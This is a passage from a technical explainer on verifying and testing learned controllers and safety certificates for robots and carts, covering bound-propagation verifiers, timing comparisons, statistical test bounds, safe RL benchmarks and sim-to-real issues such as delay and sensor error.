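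Some model errors do less harm to settling than to safety. If the motor delivers only 90 per cent of each command, the shortfall under $u = -p - v$ shrinks to zero as the cart approaches the midpoint, and the cart still stops exactly there. But an emergency stop loses the full 10 per cent of its braking, which lowers the top safe speed at 0.5 m to 0.949 m/s.

### Proving a condition at every state

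A neural network trained as a certificate may violate the certificate's conditions at states between the training samples. A verifier has to rule this out for infinitely many states, and most verifiers do so by bounding the conditions over whole boxes of states.

Take the cart without a push, for which

$$\dot V = (3p+v)\,v - (p+2v)(p+v).$$

On the box with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.1 and 0.2, the first product is at most 0.40 and the second at least 0.42. So $\dot V$ is at most $-0.02$, and one calculation covers every state in the box. On a box twice as wide in each direction, with $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 and $v$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of $+0.33$. This bound is too loose to show that $\dot V$ is negative, although its true value there never exceeds $-0.17$. The verifier therefore splits the box into four. One quarter is the first box, which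 has already passed, and the other three need further splitting.

The crude bound is loose because it lets $p$ and $v$ take different values in the two products. *Linear bound propagation* tracks how each quantity depends on the state. It bounds every operation in a network above and below by linear functions, then combines these into a linear bound for the whole expression. The worst value of that bound lies at a corner of the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe in the tutorial, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

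The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient, then tries to bound the whole domain at once, and only then starts splitting it. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that time ran out, and isn't evidence either way.

A certified region is usually curved, but the verifier accepts only boxes, so the conditions have to be restated for a box that surrounds the region. For a machine that acts in steps, the verifier checks that every state in the box either lies outside the region ($V \ge \rho$), or leads to a next state that has a lower $V$ and is still in the box. A bounded disturbance adds a variable, so a cart with a position, a velocity and one unknown push needs three-dimensional boxes.

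Like the grid test described earlier, this check does not work very close to the target, and continuous-time methods commonly exclude a small neighbourhood around it. The proof then shows that the machine enters this neighbourhood and stays there, but showing that it converges to the exact point requires a separate argument.

Barrier functions require bounds on the slope of the network as well as its value, since $\dot h$ depends on $\nabla h$. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, derive such bounds for a wide range of network types. The awkward parts are products. For two quantities $y \ge \underline y$ and $z \ge \underline z$, the product $(y - \underline y)(z - \underline z)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound:

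$$yz \ge \underline y\,z + \underline z\,y - \underline y\,\underline z.$$

On the small box above, $pv$ is therefore at least $0.5v + 0.1p - 0.05$. At the far corner this bound is 0.11, and the true value is 0.12. Vertovec and colleagues verified larger networks than the best methods based on satisfiability solvers could handle. They showed that every state has an available action that meets the barrier condition, so the learned policy still needs a filter that picks such an action.

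A *satisfiability solver* such as dReal works with the exact formula instead, searching for a state that violates it. It handles almost any dynamics, but large networks and additional state variables slow it down drastically. *Mixed-integer* solvers suit networks built from units that are either off or linear. Each unit becomes a yes-or-no variable, so a network with 100 units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations. A good solver rules out most of them without trying them. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* extends this approach to quadratic functions. Its networks are positive away from the target by construction, so fewer conditions need checking. The paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

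### How large a system a verifier can handle

Wei and colleagues timed the hardest part of the check, which is verifying that $V$ decreases under every permitted disturbance. They ran their method on one graphics card and compared it with dReal. The times in the table are for two-layer networks.

| System | State variables | dReal | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 16 minutes, with two of four trials over an hour | 0.7 seconds |
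| Cart with a pole | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

The speed comes mainly from better bounds. If a verifier uses only the steepest possible slope of a function, its error on a box is proportional to the box's width. If it also uses the slope at the centre and a limit on the curvature, the error is proportional to the width squared. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.001 then requires boxes about 0.03 wide instead of 0.001. In eight dimensions, this reduces the worst-case number of boxes from about $10^{24}$ to $10^{12}$. The grid test of Berkenkamp and colleagues uses the cruder bound, which is why it needs billions of points even for the cart.

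Even with better bounds, the time needed for the check grows exponentially with the number of state variables. It rose 38-fold from four variables to six, and 68-fold from six to eight. At that rate, a drone with twelve state variables would take years to check on the same card, though this is only a rough guide because the machines differ in more than size. Adding layers also makes the check slower. With four layers, it took 78 seconds for the cart with a pole.

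On the pendulum, the verified region covered 72 to 75 per cent of the state space, compared with 23 per cent for a standard linear controller and 29 per cent for an earlier neural method. The torque disturbance was small, at 0.1 N m plus some friction, and the motor was strong enough to lift the pendulum directly. The verification excluded a ball of radius 0.3 around the upright position. In simulation the pendulum settled to within 0.05 in about ten seconds on average, much closer than the proof guarantees.

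α,β-CROWN checked the same pendulum in 4.4 seconds, but in these tests it returned no valid result for the decrease condition on any of the larger systems. Li and colleagues do use it on a planar quadrotor, with certificates trained to be easy to verify. Their training follows the gradient of the verifier's own worst-case bound, and the resulting quadrotor controller took a fifth of the time to verify compared with one trained only on counterexamples.

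A planar quadrotor also appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), where teams had to verify that a learned Lyapunov function $V$ decreases within randomly chosen rings $c_1 < V < c_2$. The problem, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which removes the sines and cosines. A successful proof therefore applies to the network, and extends to the quadrotor only with a proven bound on the difference between the network and the equations of motion.

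A program can also differ from the theorem it implements. Yun and colleagues, whose learned backup controller kept every simulated run safe, prove safety when constraints are imposed along the whole backup route. Their program imposes them at only finitely many moments on that route, and the proof for continuous motion also requires a fast enough control rate. Small enough steps should make this harmless, but how small they must be depends on the machine.

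### What a test can establish

Testing a policy on simulated runs supports a weaker conclusion, but it takes about as much computation for a twelve-variable drone as for a cart. Li and colleagues, in their work on Zubov sampling, note that checking trajectories this way extends easily to any number of dimensions.

If a run fails with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

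$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3 per cent. A single failure raises it to about 0.47 per cent. The designer needs three million runs without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million.

The formula is valid only if the designer fixed the policy before the test. Suppose somebody trains 20 policies that each fail in 0.3 per cent of runs, tests each of them 1,000 times and reports one with a clean record. The chance that at least one policy has a clean record is 64 per cent, so that record is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. A clean record is also weak evidence if the designer repaired the policy after a failure and then repeated the same runs.

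The bound also applies only to the tested conditions, and random disturbances have much less effect than the worst ones. If the simulator draws a new push between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s² at each of the 200 steps per second, the pushes mostly cancel, and under $u = -p - v$ the cart typically stays within about 6 mm of the midpoint. A slope that produces a constant push of 0.2 m/s² moves the cart 20 cm, which even a million runs with random pushes would not reveal.

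More runs cannot show that a policy converges if each run is too short. For example, the faulty policy $u = -p + 0.001v$ adds a tiny amount of energy on every swing. A cart that starts at rest 1 cm from the midpoint is still within 1.1 cm after a minute, so it passes a one-minute test for staying within 5 cm, but it runs off the track after about two and a half hours.

A single finite run can prove that a machine reached its target or that it left the allowed set. No finite run can prove or disprove that the machine eventually stays at the target forever, because a machine that has just left may still return and stay. Ansaripour and colleagues note that reaching a set and eventually staying in it belong to different classes of property in mathematical logic, and that proving properties of the second class requires more elaborate methods.

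Tests are still the quickest way to find a policy's faults, especially if they record where the machine ends up. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) simulate a policy from many starting states and map the final states. Clusters of final states outside the goal suggest traps. To tell whether the machine is trapped or only passing through, they start new runs from each cluster and count how many reach the goal.

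For example, suppose 400 runs end at the busiest point of the goal and 100 at a peak elsewhere. The raw trap score is $100/400 = 0.25$. If 80 of every 100 new runs from that peak reach the goal, the score is multiplied by the fraction that don't, 0.2, and drops to 0.05. Nasir and Zenati found serious flaws in policies that looked successful by their reward. However, the method works on a grid of states, so it can miss a trap smaller than the grid spacing.

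### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning mostly measure how well a learner keeps its cost within a limit. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards, and each step in contact with a hazard adds to the cost. Researchers report the average reward and average cost per episode. The usual limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows a robot to be in hazards 2.5 per cent of the time. Its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, adds robots and tasks but still counts cost.

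These scores contain almost no information about settling. In Safety Gym's goal task, the goal jumps to a new place as soon as the robot arrives, so a robot loses no reward for being unable to stop. A high rank on this task is therefore evidence only about average cost.

Brunke and colleagues released safe-control-gym, a suite that comes closer to the combined task, and used it for the cart-pole comparison described earlier. Its tasks include stabilising a cart-pole and small quadrotors at a chosen state. The user can add disturbances, errors in parameters such as mass, and limits on states and actions. A good result still covers only a finite number of simulated runs, with disturbances that somebody chose. A second learner could test the worst case by searching for the most damaging disturbance, as in the game that defines the largest safe region.

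### From the simulator to the machine

Brunke and colleagues call the transfer from simulation to real systems "a research area in itself". Several of the policies described earlier have controlled real flying or driving machines, but usually in only a few demonstrations, far too few to show that the failure rate is small. Real machines also differ from simulators in ways that a bounded disturbance does not describe well.

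Delay is a common example. Suppose the motor takes 50 milliseconds to respond, and the cart is at 0.5 m and moving at 1 m/s under full thrust when the filter commands full braking. During the delay the cart moves 5 cm and gains speed, so it runs 10 cm past the end of the track. The filter has to predict the state at the moment its command takes effect.

Delay also limits how firmly a policy can hold the target. The gentle policy $u = -p - v$ remains stable with a delay of up to 0.71 seconds. The stiff policy $u = -100p - 10v$, which kept the offset from a constant push to 2 mm, becomes unstable at 0.071 seconds. A designer who tunes a policy against pushes in a simulator without delay may therefore choose one that oscillates on the real cart.

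To prepare for such differences, designers often vary masses, friction and delays at random during training. This improves typical behaviour, but good average performance across random machines does not prove how the policy will behave on a particular one. Wei and colleagues describe a stricter check for an unknown constant, such as motor strength. If the dynamics depend linearly on the constant, the verifier needs to test only its two extreme values. Otherwise the verifier must also split the constant's range into boxes, which takes longer.

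Most guarantees also assume that the policy has access to the state. The review by Brunke and colleagues assumes direct, possibly noisy measurements and does not cover estimating the state from sensor data. If the cart's position reading can be wrong by up to 2 cm and its speed reading by up to 0.05 m/s, these errors affect settling under $u = -p - v$ like an additional push of up to 0.07 m/s².

To be safe, the filter has to use the worst state that fits the readings. When the sensor shows $p = 0.5$ m, the cart may be at 0.52 m and moving 0.05 m/s faster than measured. If the filter also allows for the push of 0.2 m/s², the highest safe speed reading is 0.83 m/s.

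If the cart has no speed sensor, the controller must estimate speed from successive positions. Two readings taken 5 milliseconds apart, each wrong by up to 2 cm, can give a speed that is wrong by 8 m/s. Taking the readings half a second apart reduces the error to 0.08 m/s, but the result describes the cart's speed about a quarter of a second ago. Better estimators combine the readings with a model. A complete certificate then has to cover the estimator's error as well as the true state, which doubles the number of variables from two to four for the cart and from twelve to twenty-four for a drone.

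Li and Bastani, who check recoveries by sampling, suggest treating estimation error as part of the random disturbance. Their method assumes that the disturbance has a known distribution with a mean of zero. A miscalibrated sensor breaks this assumption because it makes the same error at every step.

### Questions to put to a claimed solution

1. Which states does the claim cover? A certified region should have a stated size, preferably as a share of the largest safe region if anyone can compute it. The claim should also say whether the machine stays in that region on its way to the target, and how close to the target it ends up.

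2. Which disturbances does it allow? "Robust" may refer to random noise with a known distribution, to a constant offset, or to every push within a bound. Only the last matches the worst-case requirement, and the bound needs a justification. Delays and sensor errors belong here too.

3. Which model does the evidence rely on? It may be a set of exact equations, a simulator, or a network trained to imitate one of these. To carry a proof over to the real machine, somebody has to bound the difference between the machine and the model.

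4. Did the researchers prove the property or sample it? For a proof, ask whether a verifier checked every state in the region, which neighbourhood of the target it left out, and whether the running program matches the theorem. For a test, ask how many independent runs there were, how the researchers chose the starting states and pushes, and whether they changed the policy afterwards.

5. Is the machine safe during training, or only afterwards? Kushwaha and Biron write that most real-world applications need safety during training as well. A policy trained in a simulator and verified before its first real run can do without it. A policy that goes on learning on the machine cannot, and every update can invalidate a certificate that covered the old policy.
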